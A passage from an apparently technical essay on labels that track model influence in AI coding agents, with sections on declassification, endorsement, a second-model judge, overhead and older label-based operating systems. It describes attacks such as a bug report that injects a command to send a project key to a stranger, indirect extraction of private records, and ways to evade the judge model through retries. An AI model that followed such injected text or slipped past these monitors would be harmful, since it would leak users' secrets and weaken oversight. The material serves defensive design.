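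| Who | Only the owner of a calendar may let the agent share it | Only a project's maintainer may approve its build files |
| Where | Data may leave only through the email tool | Only a separate review program may change a file's label |
| When | The agent may send a software key once the customer has paid | A package counts as trusted once its signature has passed a check |

An exception that leaves one of these questions open can release more than its author intended. Suppose a shop's agent may log four digits of a card number, but no rule specifies who chooses which four. An attacker can then arrange several purchases, get different digits logged each time and assemble the whole number. Endorsement has a similar weakness: if a developer approves a Makefile one line at a time, an agent could spread a harmful command over several lines that each look harmless.

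Sabelfeld and Sands also require that an exception not hide other leaks. In the Makefile example, approving the Makefile should not remove the label from the download script it runs.

### Keeping attackers out of the decision

Flowsh's policy for websites follows robust declassification, which Zdancewic and Myers proposed in 2001. As Sabelfeld and Sands explain the exact condition, if an attacker who only watches a system can't tell two possible secrets apart, an attacker who also interferes with it must not be able to either. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, give a one-line program that fails this test:

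```
p := u * s
```

Here `s` is secret, everyone can read `p`, and an attacker can change `u`. While `u` is zero, `p` reveals nothing about `s`, but the attacker can set `u` to 1 and read the secret.

An attacker may also control the condition for a release. In Askarov and Myers' example, a service publishes new data only if the time of the request is after the embargo ends. If the service takes that time from the request, anyone can get the data early by stating a later time. An agent would have the same flaw if it relied on an email for the time an embargo ends.

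Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a channel in Teams, its workplace chat program, applies robust declassification to an agent. The policy tries these rules in order:

1. If the context label is trusted, allow the message.
2. Otherwise, look up the channel's members. If the message's label lists all of them as permitted readers, allow it.
3. If some members aren't permitted readers, ask the user and name those members.

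In Microsoft's example, the agent wants to post that a new model will be announced on Friday. The text is trusted, and only two people are allowed to read it. Rule 1 doesn't apply because the context is untrusted, which means a stranger may have influenced the decision to post. If the channel contains only those two people, rule 2 allows the message. If Marco is also a member, the user has to decide whether he may learn the date. An injected instruction can cause the agent to ask the user, but it can't reveal the date to Marco without the user's approval.

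Rule 1 depends on the assumption, which Costa and colleagues state explicitly, that a release from a trusted context is intentional. It therefore doesn't guard against the model's own mistakes, and neither does Flowsh's policy. If the system treated *model* as a kind of untrusted influence, rule 1 would never apply to an agent, because a model generates all of an agent's calls. The agent could still freely send data to people already allowed to read it, and a person would decide whether anyone else could receive it.

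### Trusting only what the author could read

Robust declassification depends on integrity labels, so a careless endorsement can undermine it. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) illustrates this with a sealed-bid auction. Alice and Bob send their bids to an auctioneer they both trust, and the labels prevent each from reading the other's bid before the auction ends. But the labels don't prevent Bob from submitting "Alice's bid plus one" without knowing the amount. The auctioneer endorses both bids and announces them, and Bob wins by the smallest possible margin. The release satisfies robust declassification because both bids count as trusted by then.

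Cecchetti and colleagues prevent this with transparent endorsement, which lets a system endorse data only if whoever supplied it could have read it. Bob couldn't read a bid computed from Alice's, so the auctioneer must not endorse it. They use the term "nonmalleable information flow" for this rule combined with robust declassification.

An agent can make the same mistake as the auctioneer. Suppose a stranger uses a bug report to tell a coding agent to add a web address to the project's settings, with the project's secret key at the end. The stranger can't read the key but has decided where it goes. In Flowsh's notation, the new line is (U, H), untrusted and confidential. If the developer mistakes the line for an ordinary setting and endorses it, it becomes (T, H), and Flowsh's test policy lets commands send (T, H) data to any website. The next command that contacts the address could deliver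 the key to the stranger.

With Flowsh's labels, where H means that the attacker can't read the data, nonmalleable information flow permits these changes, provided that the attacker can't influence the decision to make them:

| Data | May it become trusted? | May it become public? |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted and public (U, L) | Yes | It already is |
| Trusted and confidential (T, H) | It already is | Yes |
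| Untrusted and confidential (U, H) | No | No |

The last row is awkward for agents because it describes the combination of data for which Flowsh most needed an approver. When a person approves an upload from such a command, the guarantee does not cover the release, whose safety then depends on that person's judgement.

Developers can avoid some of these cases by changing the order of the work. If an agent has to choose a software package from strangers' web pages and then run it on a private document, the developer could review the choice before the agent opens the document. Endorsement is still permitted then because the data is (U, L), but it is no longer permitted once the agent has read both the web pages and the document.

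Kanniwadi and Myers give a reason to accept these restrictions. They have a machine-checked proof that if a program passes their checks, an attacker who can interfere at any time can achieve no more than one who can interfere only where the program relaxes a label. A reviewer can therefore concentrate on those places. The proof covers a small programming language, and extending it to a developer's terminal would require tracking every flow there.

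### What a person's approval is worth

Most coding agents rely on the user as the endorser. Anthropic has reported that users approve about 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, but that figure alone can't establish whether they read the prompts first. If one prompt in 100 is harmful, a careful user who refuses it and six others has the same approval rate as a user who refuses seven at random, but the second user has a 93% chance of approving the harmful one. To tell these users apart, researchers would need to know how often people refuse prompts known to be harmful.

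Fewer requests might help people read each one more carefully, but Flowsh's tests used a simulated approver and couldn't measure this.

A person also needs to know what they are endorsing, and the ClickFix victims who pasted commands did not. A prompt that displays only `make` doesn't show the developer what the build will read. A tracker could add that the build will read a Makefile from one exchange with a model and a download script from another, and that nobody has approved the script. This information isn't complete, since a program may open other files as it runs, but it directs the developer to the script that needs review.

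Sabelfeld and Sands propose robust endorsement, a rule that untrusted data must not influence the decision to trust something. Developers often approve a command because the agent has explained why it is needed. That explanation is model output, so the model has influenced both the command and the decision to trust it. If an attacker's web page has misled the agent, the explanation may repeat the attacker's reasons.

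A person who works with an agent can't avoid its influence altogether, but the approval window can leave out the agent's explanation of the action. It can show the exact command, where its inputs came from and who would gain access to the data. Microsoft suggests that label-based dialogs highlight the last two. An attacker can't change that information without changing the labels, though the text of the command may still be misleading.

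### A second model as the judge

A second model can review every action without getting tired. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, a system that uses one to decide when an agent may release information derived from private records. FlowSeal addresses declassification, but it shows what happens when a model is allowed to make exceptions.

In one scenario, Jane's agent has access to Mark's mental health diagnosis, and his former wife, Emily, wants to learn it. She asks indirectly, either by creating a shared page for "professional notes" and asking Jane to fill in a section, or by listing true and false diagnoses and asking Jane to delete the wrong ones. In the second case, the agent reveals the diagnosis without writing it, because only the true entries remain.

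FlowSeal handles such requests in four steps:

1. Private records carry labels that name their owner. When the agent reads a record, FlowSeal notes it.
2. Ordinary code intercepts every attempt to write or share something. It allows writes to recipients the owner trusts and blocks writes to those on a blacklist.
3. For any other recipient, if private records could have influenced the text, a separate model receives those records and the proposed text. It doesn't receive the conversation with the agent.
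4. The model answers only SAFE or BLOCKED. After SAFE, the write goes ahead. After BLOCKED, the agent can rewrite the text or ask the owner for consent.

The code determines when a check is necessary, so Emily can't avoid it by making her request look like routine work. A defence that relied on instructions in the agent's prompt leaked 52.2% of the private items to the shared-page attack and 75.6% to the deletion attack, while FlowSeal leaked 0.5% and 2.3%. Across all the simulated attacks, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3%.

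The team also replaced the judge with fixed answers and measured leaks under the shared-page attack:

| Judge | Private items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always answers SAFE | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| Always answers BLOCKED | 1.3% | 0% |

Adding the judge removed about 98% of the leaks that remained when every text passed, and reduced completed tasks by 7 percentage points. These results cover the whole system, so they don't measure how often the judge is wrong about a single text. The smallest rates may also be imprecise. Blocking every text still left 1.3% of items leaked, possibly because another model scored the results and can also make mistakes.

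Shim and colleagues report that the judge sometimes misses private facts when the agent rephrases them, and sometimes blocks harmless text that mentions a record by name. In one run, it passed a vaguer draft about Mark when the agent asked for a check, but blocked the content when the agent tried to put it on the page. The second check prevented the leak, but the different results show that a label can depend on when the check happens.

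Retries make such inconsistency more serious. Suppose the judge wrongly passes a revealing text 2% of the time and each attempt is independent. After ten rewrites, the chance that at least one gets through is

```
1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 0.18
```

Real attempts wouldn't be independent, but a system that allows unlimited rewrites still can't rely on the error rate for a single check. Shim and colleagues also expect that an attacker could split one fact across several harmless-looking messages, similar to the attack on the card number.

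The judge's input is another weakness. The judge reads text that the agent wrote at an outsider's request, and that text could contain instructions for it. The team excluded prompt injection from its threat model, so the results don't cover this case.

FlowSeal can also withhold too much information. In a test where the owner was willing to consent and the recipient's request was legitimate, it delivered only 32.7% of the private items, while the prompt-based defences delivered 61.0–85.6%. With FlowSeal, the agent asked for consent less often, so the owner had fewer chances to give it.

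A second model can't remove the *model* label from the first model's command by approving it. The approval is itself model output, so the join of the two labels is still *model*. The approval may be good evidence that the command is safe, and a policy could accept it for low-risk actions without removing the label.

### Tests, signatures and fixed choices

Ordinary programs can also endorse data, and they give the same answer every time. Askarov and Myers describe checked endorsement, in which a program tests an untrusted value and trusts it only if the test succeeds. In a variant of their embargo example, the service accepts a time from the requester only after confirming that it is in the past. A monitor could treat a deletion in the agent's Makefile the same way:

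```
if target is inside the project's build folder
    then endorse target for deletion
    else ask the developer
```

The developer doesn't need to know why the model chose the folder, because any folder that passes is acceptable. The check does have to cover every way of naming a location, since `build/../photos` starts with `build` but refers to a folder outside it.

Software tests establish less, because they show only that a program behaved correctly on the tested inputs. A build can pass every test of the finished program while its Makefile also uploads a private key. If the agent wrote or edited the tests, a passing result carries the *model* label from both the code and the tests. Tests that a person wrote and the agent can't change are better evidence. The system still has to run them in a sandbox, because testing the code means running it before anyone has endorsed it.

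A digital signature shows that someone with a particular key signed a file and that nobody has changed the file since. Sabelfeld and Sands mention verifying a signature as a natural condition for endorsement. The signature identifies who endorsed the file, but that person may not have read it. If the agent can use the developer's key, the signature doesn't even show whether the developer or the agent signed the file.

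A fourth method limits what the model can return. Suppose an agent reads a stranger's bug report and then chooses one of four actions: `build`, `test`, `clean` or `release`. By the formula for fixed answers, each choice carries at most

```
log₂ 4 = 2 bits
```

If the model nearly always chooses `build`, each choice carries less than two bits on average. But an attacker who controls the report may be able to force any of the four actions, so a policy should count the full two bits per choice. If outsiders can observe the actions, 64 choices could reveal a 128-bit key that the agent has read.

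Such a restriction can serve as endorsement because a person can examine all the possible answers in advance. If the developer would accept any of the first three actions at any time, the system can trust the choice among them, even when a stranger influenced it. `release` should be left off the list because publishing an unfinished program could do harm. Leaving it off removes most of the danger, although it lowers the limit only from 2 bits to about 1.6.

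The restriction covers only the name of the action. `clean` can run any commands the Makefile lists under that name, so a model that can edit the Makefile can change what the action does while still choosing from the list.

### Removing the label or adding the approver

Once an endorser has approved a model-influenced file, the simplest option is to change its label from *model* to *human*. Policies then need no special cases, and the developer's build can use the network again. But *human* would no longer rule out model output among the inputs. It would cover both a Makefile that a person wrote and one that a person accepted after a glance.

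The alternative is to keep *model* and add a second label that names the approver. If the developer approves the agent's Makefile in the evening and builds the project the next morning, the options differ as follows:

| Label after approval | What the log shows | If the download proves harmful |
|---|---|---|
| *human* | The developer ran a human-written build | Nothing in the file's label leads to the model |
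| *model*, with a one-time exception | The developer ran a model-influenced build | The label leads to the model but not to the approval |
| *model*, approved by the developer | The developer ran a model-influenced build that the developer had approved | The labels lead to both |

The two labels need different rules for combining. Adding the approver to the set of possible writers in Costa and colleagues' finer labels would be wrong, since it would present the developer as another possible author. Approvals should instead combine by intersection, because a result has a person's full approval only if that person approved every part that needed it. Let M be the set of model exchanges that influenced a file, and A the set of people who approved it:

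```
(M₁, A₁) ⊔ (M₂, A₂) = (M₁ ∪ M₂, A₁ ∩ A₂)
```

A file that no model influenced has an empty M and needs no approval, so its A contains everyone. In the Makefile example, the labels would develop like this:

1. The agent writes the Makefile during exchange 12. The label is ({12}, ∅), with no approver.
2. The developer reads the file and approves it. The label becomes ({12}, {developer}).
3. The next morning, `make` opens the Makefile and takes on the same label. The monitor allows the build to start.
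4. The build opens a download script from exchange 15 that nobody has approved. The label becomes ({12, 15}, ∅), and the monitor stops the process before it contacts the network.

If the agent edits the Makefile again, the approval disappears automatically. The agent's process has no approver, so the file it writes has none either.

Intersection is still permissive, because two files that are harmless separately can be harmful together. One might copy a private key into a temporary folder, and the other might upload everything in that folder. A stricter system would require a new approval for each combination. An approval could also specify its purpose, so that permission to build a program on one computer doesn't also allow publishing it.

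The second label can also name other kinds of endorser, such as a test suite or a second model. An investigator could then discount approvals from a test that later turned out to be faulty. A policy could accept a test's approval for a local build but require a person's approval for a release. The agent must not be able to edit the record, because it could then add the developer's name and approve its own work.

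The record of a person's approval should include what the window displayed. Otherwise, the log could make a developer look responsible for a script they never saw. Emily's attack shows the same problem with consent. When an owner agrees to share records, FlowSeal marks the recipient as trusted for those records, but an investigator would also need to know what reason the owner was given.

Keeping both labels also reduces the harm from label creep. In the earlier example, where models influenced 5% of the files, about 92% of 50-file builds carried *model*. Suppose people have approved 95% of the influenced files. Only 0.25% of all files are then both influenced and unapproved, and the chance that a build includes at least one is

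```
1 − 0.9975^50 ≈ 0.12
```

A monitor that stops only unapproved influence would interrupt about 12% of builds instead of 92%, and the log would still record the model's part in all of them. The reduction would be the same even if people had approved the files without reading them.

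## What tracking costs

Besides the time people spend on approvals, tracking takes machine time, because the tracker has to update labels whenever data moves. The overhead depends mainly on granularity, meaning how large a unit each label covers. Suppose `make` starts a compiler that reads a source file and writes a compiled one. A tracker that labels processes and files acts only when the compiler starts, opens a file or writes one. A tracker that labels individual values inside the compiler has to act at almost every instruction, of which there may be billions. If an agent started the build, the agent program could update a single label for the whole tool call.

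Finer labels are more accurate but harder to introduce. According to Krohn and Tromer's *Noninterference for a Practical DIFC-Based Operating System*, tracking inside a programming language is finer than tracking in an operating system, but developers have to rewrite their programs for it, whereas an operating system can run existing ones.

### Labels on every value

libdft, a taint tracker for ordinary Linux programs, works at the level of single instructions. It keeps a tag for each processor register and each byte of memory. While a program runs, a tool called Pin rewrites its machine code so that extra code updates the tags:

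```
copy a to b       tag(b) := tag(a)
add a to b        tag(b) := tag(b) ∪ tag(a)
set b to zero     tag(b) := ∅
```

With tags this fine, a compiler process that handles 50 source files could in principle keep their labels separate, instead of marking every file it compiles after the first model-influenced one.

In tests, libdft made four common programs for archiving, compressing and copying files take 3.65 times as long on average. The slowdown ranged from 1.14 times for work that mostly waits for the disk to 6 times for heavy compression. Firefox took seven to eight times as long to display websites. The slowdown doesn't depend on how much data carries a tag, so it would affect even a build that no model had influenced. These measurements are from the early 2010s, but *Sdft* (2021), a paper on speeding up this kind of tracking, still ranked libdft and its 64-bit successor as the leading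 tools of their type and described their slowdown as relatively moderate.

libdft also ignores implicit flows. An older tracker, Dytan, can follow some of them. It made the compression program gzip take 30 times as long without implicit flows and 50 times as long with them, and the second setting could also taint large amounts of unrelated data. Paying more for tracking can therefore make label creep worse.

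TaintDroid reduced the overhead of tracking by labelling variables in Android apps. At the time, Android ran apps through an interpreter, a program that carries out an app's code step by step, so the developers could add label tracking there. Each variable could carry up to 32 different labels, such as "location" or "phone number". On a benchmark that keeps the processor busy, the 2010 version scored 14% lower than unmodified Android, and a later version had an overhead of 32%. Opening an app took 3% longer and taking a photo 29% longer. The slowdown was small enough for tests with real apps, and 15 of the 30 popular apps in the 2010 study sent the user's location to advertising servers.

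Part of the saving came from not tracking compiled libraries, which did much of the heavy computation, such as drawing the screen. TaintDroid only estimated which labels their results should carry. This shortcut would help little in the Makefile example, because the compiler and most other programs in a build are themselves compiled code.

### Labels on processes and files

An operating system can update labels only at system calls, without tracking a program's calculations. *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* reported acceptable performance for an operating system built around labels. HiStar ran some tests faster than Linux and others more slowly. It was slower at starting new processes, which happens constantly during a software build. Flume added labels to ordinary Linux through a monitor outside the kernel. Programs under Flume's control had to send the monitor a message in place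 of most system calls, which made a wiki run about 30–40% slower.

*Laminar* makes a different objection, that operating systems are inefficient at tracking information through a program's data structures. It therefore uses one system of labels for both files and objects in the program's memory.

The newer agent monitors avoid Flume's detour because their eBPF programs run inside the kernel. ActPlane, for instance, stores an object's labels as 64 bits and joins two sets with a single processor operation. The measured costs are:

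| System | What carries a label | Test, compared with running without tracking | Added cost | Can it block actions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| libdft | Registers and bytes of memory | Four file utilities | 265% more time on average | Only through tools built on it |
| TaintDroid (2010) | Variables, messages and files | Processor-bound app benchmark | 14% | No |
| Flume | Processes and files | A wiki | 30–40% | Yes |
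| Agent-Warden | Processes and files | Repeated process and file operations | 0.2–3.5% | No |
| AgentLoupe | Threads, processes, files and sockets | Three coding-agent tasks | 4.5–8.0% | No |
| ActPlane | Processes, files and network endpoints | Replayed agent session; Linux kernel build | 1.9%; 6.5–8.4% | Yes |
| Flowsh, one command | Whole commands and files | Nine short commands in a plain sandbox | 412–982 ms, up from 61–78 ms | Yes |
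| Flowsh, whole task | Whole commands and files | Knowledge tasks and Terminal-Bench in a plain sandbox | 17–34% more time, 17–55% more tokens | Yes |

The rows don't form a ranking, because the tests measured different things. Cui and colleagues timed Agent-Warden without a model, by repeating a cycle of starting processes and reading, writing and renaming files 1,000 times. The smallest overhead was 0.2% on a fast desktop processor, with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, so it could easily have been zero. On a slower ARM processor, the overhead was 3.5%.

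Bao and colleagues timed AgentLoupe with a live model, whose number of turns changes from run to run. The 8% figure comes from a code-writing task that took 108 seconds instead of 100, averaged over five runs, and the model may account for some of those eight seconds. Their compilation test isolates the tracker better. AgentLoupe added no measurable time to the build with label passing switched off, and 7.7% with it on. AgentSight, which passes no labels and matches records afterwards, added 1.7%. Nearly all of AgentLoupe's slowdown in that test therefore came from passing the labels that make a delayed attack traceable.

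Zheng and colleagues measured ActPlane with its rules loaded but never triggered, so their figures leave out the time an agent spends recovering from a blocked action. Flowsh's figures include work that the kernel monitors don't do, such as setting up a fresh sandbox for every command and, in the whole-task figures, making extra calls to the model.

### Why a slow model hides the cost

An agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, and the tracker adds nothing to that wait:

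```
overhead = extra tracking time / (machine time + time waiting for the model)
```

Suppose a command runs for one second, the tracker adds 8% to its running time, and the model then takes nine seconds to choose the next step. The tracker has added 0.08 seconds to a ten-second step, or 0.8%. With a faster model the share would be larger, reaching 4% if the model answered in one second. If the developer runs the same command in a terminal, the overhead is the full 8%.

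Zheng and colleagues found that with 100 ActPlane rules loaded, opening a file took 13.4 microseconds instead of 0.58, about 23 times as long. But a command that opens 1,000 files would take only about 13 milliseconds longer, while a single model turn takes 2 to 10 seconds. With 32 rules, ActPlane slowed a replayed agent session by 1.9%. It added 6.5% to the time of a kernel build, which starts processes and opens files without pausing for a model.

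The build figure is the relevant one for tracking a model's influence, because the tracker also has to cover commands the developer runs in a terminal the morning after the agent finishes. An overhead of 8% would add 48 seconds to a ten-minute build. Most developers would probably accept that, but few would accept a build that takes several times as long, as it might under libdft.

Flowsh adds about 0.3 to 0.9 seconds to each command, a delay that is noticeable even compared with the time a model takes to respond. Most of the delay comes from working out which files the command read and starting another process to look up their labels. Kim and colleagues expect preparing the sandbox in advance to save some time.

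### The cost in tokens

An agent program can compare two labels in almost no time. The expense of tracking at this level comes from the model's extra work, which users usually pay for by the token. CaMeL needs extra tokens to write and correct its programs and to query the quarantined model. In Debenedetti and colleagues' own tests on AgentDojo, it typically used nearly three times as many tokens as ordinary tool calling.

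Flowsh lets the agent choose its steps one at a time, and its token overhead is lower. On knowledge tasks with an approver, it made 25% more model calls and used 55% more tokens than the plain sandbox. Token use rose more than the number of calls because each call also included instructions about labels and variables and descriptions of additional tools.

Extra calls account for only part of the extra time. On Terminal-Bench with an approver, runs took 34% longer but made only 2% more calls. These averages cover only completed runs, and the two systems did not complete exactly the same ones, so the percentages are approximate.

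### The cost in people's time

Flowsh uses more machine time but can save a person's time, because it needs fewer approvals. In Kim and colleagues' tests, where a simulated approver answered at once, a completed Terminal-Bench task took 32 seconds longer with Flowsh than with the permissive sandbox but needed 0.4 approvals instead of 9.7. Flowsh would therefore finish sooner overall if a person needed more than about 3.4 seconds for each approval, or about 2.3 seconds on the knowledge tasks. Anyone who reads a command before approving it is likely to take longer than that, although a sandbox that lets known harmless commands through without approval would reduce this advantage.

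Someone first has to set up the labels, though. Flowsh has ten configuration items, including the default label for files, the labels for particular websites, and the highest label that each folder or website may receive. Kim and colleagues chose the file labels to suit each knowledge task. The results therefore depend on someone having already decided which documents are confidential and which sources are trustworthy, and having kept those decisions up to date.

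Models can do much of the policy writing. Zheng and colleagues translated 607 written instructions into ActPlane rules this way in 34 minutes, for about $17. They estimate from typical pay that an engineer's work would cost roughly $11 per rule, or about $6,700 for the same set, but they didn't time anyone writing rules.

A rule that compiles can still be wrong, so people still need to check it. When the team showed the agent evidence of 28 violations that its rules had failed to correct and let it revise them once, the new rules dealt with 26. In everyday use, someone would first have to notice that a rule had failed. Kim and colleagues argue that complex sets of rules are hard to configure correctly, which is partly why they limited Flowsh's settings to labels and simple policies.

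The effort of adapting software has fallen further. *Information flow control for secure web sites*, the thesis that introduced Flume, says that earlier DIFC systems required a major shift in how programmers develop applications. Adapting a wiki of about 100,000 lines to Flume meant changing 2% of its code and adding a trusted program of about 1,000 lines to decide what information could leave. The agent monitors run most existing programs unchanged. The agent's own tools can still need work. Kim and colleagues, for example, had to connect their agent's file-writing and web tools to Flowsh's labels. Programs that communicate in ways Flowsh doesn't monitor, such as HTTP/3, have to use another method or fail.

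The biggest drawback of tracking is probably that the agent leaves more tasks undone. When nobody could approve exceptions, Flowsh completed about 35 fewer knowledge tasks per 100 than the permissive sandbox. Running 100 such tasks would take only about 19 minutes longer, but a person would need almost three hours to finish the 35, even at five minutes each. The permissive sandbox would avoid that extra work, but it isn't a safe alternative, since every attack against it succeeded.

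For trackers that label processes and files, human effort is now a larger obstacle than machine time or token use. Instruction-level tracking is still too slow for everyday builds, and a company that runs thousands of agents would notice a 50% higher token bill. The evidence on human effort is weaker, because neither Kim and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues measured how long people spend writing labels, correcting rules or dealing with blocked work.

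Recording which commands a model influenced takes little configuration, since AgentLoupe attaches its identifiers automatically. Most of people's effort goes into using the *model* label to restrict commands.

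## What happened to earlier systems built on labels

Researchers and companies have built systems around labels since the 1960s. Most of these systems have disappeared, but a few kinds of label are now standard on ordinary computers. This history helps in judging whether labels for agents could catch on, although a system can fail for reasons unrelated to its labels, such as poor support for new hardware.

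### Military systems and Trusted Solaris

Military and intelligence agencies wanted people with different clearances to share one computer, an arrangement called multilevel security. Efstathopoulos, Krohn and colleagues describe the usual design in *Labels and Event Processes in the Asbestos Operating System*. A label combines a level with a set of categories, like the levels and compartments of ADEPT-50. Most of these systems had to support at least 16 levels and 64 categories, and a security administrator defined them for everyone.

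Sun Microsystems brought such labels to the desktop with Trusted Solaris, a version of its Solaris operating system. Its users included a US military intelligence programme, which ran it on its workstations. Every window had a label, and the system checked each attempt to copy text from one window to another. A user could paste freely between windows with the same label, but needed special authorization to paste from a secret report into an unclassified email.

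A desktop like this could label a chatbot's window *model* and check every command a developer copied from it. However, text that passed the check took on the label of its new window, so the authorization worked like the reset described earlier, in which a person's deliberate act removes the *model* label.

Sun moved the label features into ordinary Solaris in 2006. Oracle, which later bought Sun, removed the labelled desktop in 2018 but kept labels on files and processes.

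Multilevel systems never had a reliable way to move information to a lower level. Suppose an analyst deletes the top-secret passages from a report so that a colleague with a lower clearance can read it. The system still labels the edited copy top secret because it can't determine what the analyst removed. Someone with special authority has to override the label, and may miss a secret still hidden in the file. Some organisations avoid the problem by using a separate computer for each level.

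Unlike an agent's owner, the governments that used these systems already had classification rules, staff to apply them, and legal reasons to accept the inconvenience.

### Letting each owner set the rules

Myers and Liskov's decentralized label model of 1997 made it possible to do without the central administrator. A label in this model is a set of policies, each consisting of an owner and the readers that owner permits. For example, a log that combines a developer's notes with a client's data might have this label:

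```
{ developer: developer, tester;   client: client, tester }
```

The log has two lists of permitted readers, one controlled by the developer and the other by the client. Only the tester is on both lists, so only the tester may read the log. The developer can add the client to the first list, which would let the client read the log too, but can't add themselves to the client's list. The join of two labels keeps every policy from both.

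Jif, a version of the Java language, implements this model and checks most flows before a program runs. In *Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions*, Krohn, Yip and colleagues (2007) note that Jif can give only particular functions the right to relax a label. An operating system usually has to give that right to a whole process.

### Asbestos and HiStar

Several university groups then built the idea into operating systems, so that programs in any language could use it. In Asbestos (2005), any process can create a new category of label and gets the right to declassify data in it. Each process has a *send* label, which records what has influenced it, and a *receive* label, which sets the most restrictive data it will accept. In simplified form, the rules for a message from P to Q are:

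```
allowed if    send(P) ⊑ receive(Q)
afterwards    send(Q) := send(Q) ⊔ send(P)
```

Efstathopoulos and colleagues tested Asbestos with a web server. Under the label rules alone, a server process that handled requests from many users would soon carry all their labels and be unable to reply to any of them. Asbestos therefore lets one process keep an isolated context for each user. This is a form of the remedy for label creep described earlier, which divides a long-running process into units of work.

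Automatic label changes can themselves leak information. Suppose a process knows a secret bit and sends a message to a helper only if the bit is 1. The message raises the helper's label, so the helper can no longer use the network. An outsider who had been receiving regular signals from the helper sees them stop and learns that the bit is 1. Krohn and Tromer argue that Asbestos is inherently susceptible to such leaks.

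In HiStar (2006), a process has to request a higher label before it can read more restricted data. Most of the agent monitors described earlier have gone back to automatic label changes, because existing programs such as `make` aren't written to request them. This brings back the leak for confidentiality labels, but the leak matters less for a *model* label, which records influence and doesn't protect a secret.

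HiStar's main example is a virus scanner, which has to read all of a user's private files but should never send them anywhere. The open-source scanner ClamAV has more than 40,000 lines of code, too many for most users to check. Zeldovich and colleagues therefore launched it from a 110-line program called `wrap`. The scanner runs with a label that keeps it off the network and prevents it from changing the user's files. Only `wrap` has the right to remove this label, and it passes the scan's result to the user. If `wrap` and the kernel work correctly, even a malicious scanner can't directly send the files to an attacker. ContractWarden's `no_egress` mark restricts an agent similarly, but nothing like `wrap` can release a harmless result during the task.

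Ordinary Unix programs needed some exceptions to HiStar's rules. Unix normally notifies a program when another program it started has ended, but the timing can reveal a secret. HiStar lets the owner of a label permit up to three such leaks: that a program has ended, that it needs more storage, and that it has created a file with a certain name.

### A Flume example

Flume (2007) applied similar rules to processes on Linux. A tag is a single element of a label, and each tag *t* has two associated rights: *t*+ to add it and *t*− to remove it. For integrity, the rules for a process without special rights are:

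```
to read a file:       tags(process) ⊆ tags(file)
to write to a file:   tags(file) ⊆ tags(process)
```

In an example from Krohn and colleagues, Charlie wants to edit `/etc/rc`, a file that determines which programs start with full control of the machine. Other users often install software, so Charlie's editor might load a library that someone has tampered with.

1. A trusted program, the certifier, creates the tag *v* for "vendor-certified". It gives every process *v*− but keeps *v*+ to itself.
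2. The certifier adds *v* to the approved editor and its libraries. `/etc/rc` also has *v*.
3. When Charlie asks to edit the file, the certifier starts a process with the label {*v*}, takes away its right *v*+, and runs the editor there.
4. The editor tries to load a library without *v*, and Flume refuses.
5. The editor may use *v*− to remove its own tag and load the library. But it then can't write to `/etc/rc`, and it can't get the tag back without *v*+.

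Flume can't control what comes from the keyboard, so it treats keystrokes like network data, as untrusted input without integrity tags. In one example, an editor can accept a user's typing only through a program that has the rights to endorse it.

The same method could protect the developer's build, with a tag *h* meaning "no model output". The agent would run without *h*, so it couldn't change a tagged Makefile, but it could create an untagged one. If `make` started with *h* the next morning, Flume would refuse to let it open the new Makefile. The developer would have to run the build without *h* or get someone with *h*+ to endorse the file. AgentLoupe would instead let `make` open the file and would change the label on the `make` process. With Flume, the developer has to decide before model output influences the build, but Flume interrupts any build that includes such output.

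### Laminar, DStar and the fate of the research systems

*Laminar* (2009) labelled both files and the objects in a Java program. Programs could access labelled data only within marked blocks of code, called security regions, so developers could adapt a program one part at a time instead of rewriting all of it.

DStar (2008), by HiStar's designers, extended labels to several machines. Each machine runs a program called an exporter, which sends and receives labelled messages. The name of each category includes the public key of the exporter that created it, so other machines don't need a central authority to check signed statements about who may handle the data. An exporter sends restricted data only to machines that the category's owner trusts to enforce the label. Such a system could keep the *model* label on a Makefile that a developer sends to a colleague, but only if both computers ran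 compatible software.

| System | What the researchers ran | What had to be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | A web server that kept users' data separate | The kernel, file system and network software, and three parts of the server |
| HiStar | A virus scanner, a login service, a private-network client and a web server | A kernel of under 16,000 lines and small programs such as `wrap` |
| Flume | A wiki | The Linux kernel, Flume's monitor and its helpers, and a small security module for the wiki |
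| Laminar | Four Java applications | Linux and a modified Java virtual machine |
| DStar | A web server spread over several machines | The operating system and exporter on each machine, for the data it handled |

None of these systems came into general use. Asbestos was a prototype, and Zeldovich and colleagues had no experience of administering HiStar in production. Krohn and colleagues note that a new operating system doesn't automatically get the new hardware support and other improvements that Linux receives. Flume avoided that problem by running on Linux, but it wasn't widely adopted either, so compatibility was probably not the only obstacle. Each application still needed someone to design its labels and write trusted code to handle exceptions.

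### Integrity levels in Windows

Windows has had integrity labels since Vista. Microsoft's *Mandatory Integrity Control* lists four levels: low, medium, high and system. An ordinary user's programs run at medium, and programs with administrator rights run at high. A low-level process can't write to a medium-level file, even if the file's owner allows it. Microsoft's *How the Integrity Mechanism Is Implemented in Windows Vista* adds that a process can't open a higher-level process to read or change it. This would help protect a tracker from an agent running at a lower level.

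Microsoft's *What is the Windows Integrity Mechanism?* lists automatic assignment of integrity levels as a design goal, so users don't have to configure them. Internet Explorer used the low level to contain web pages that tried to take over the browser.

Windows doesn't follow the low-water mark, so a medium-level program that reads a low-level file stays at medium. However, the label on a program's own file can lower the level at which the program starts. In an example from Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design*, a user at a medium-level command prompt starts a calculator whose program file has the low label, and the calculator runs at low.

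An agent's Makefile would get around this rule. If the agent ran at low, the files it created would be labeled low, and a program it compiled would run at low even when the developer started it. But when the developer runs `make`, the ordinary `make` program runs at medium. Reading the agent's Makefile doesn't lower that level, so the commands in the Makefile also run at medium.

### The Mark of the Web

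The Mark of the Web is a label that Windows browsers and other programs attach to files from the internet. They store it next to the file's contents, in a hidden stream called `Zone.Identifier`. When someone opens a marked program, Windows can check the program's reputation and display a warning. Office opens marked documents in a restricted mode.

The mark is similar to the untrusted label in an agent system, but Windows doesn't automatically copy it when a program reads one file and writes another. When a user unpacks a downloaded archive, the unpacking program has to copy the mark to the extracted files.

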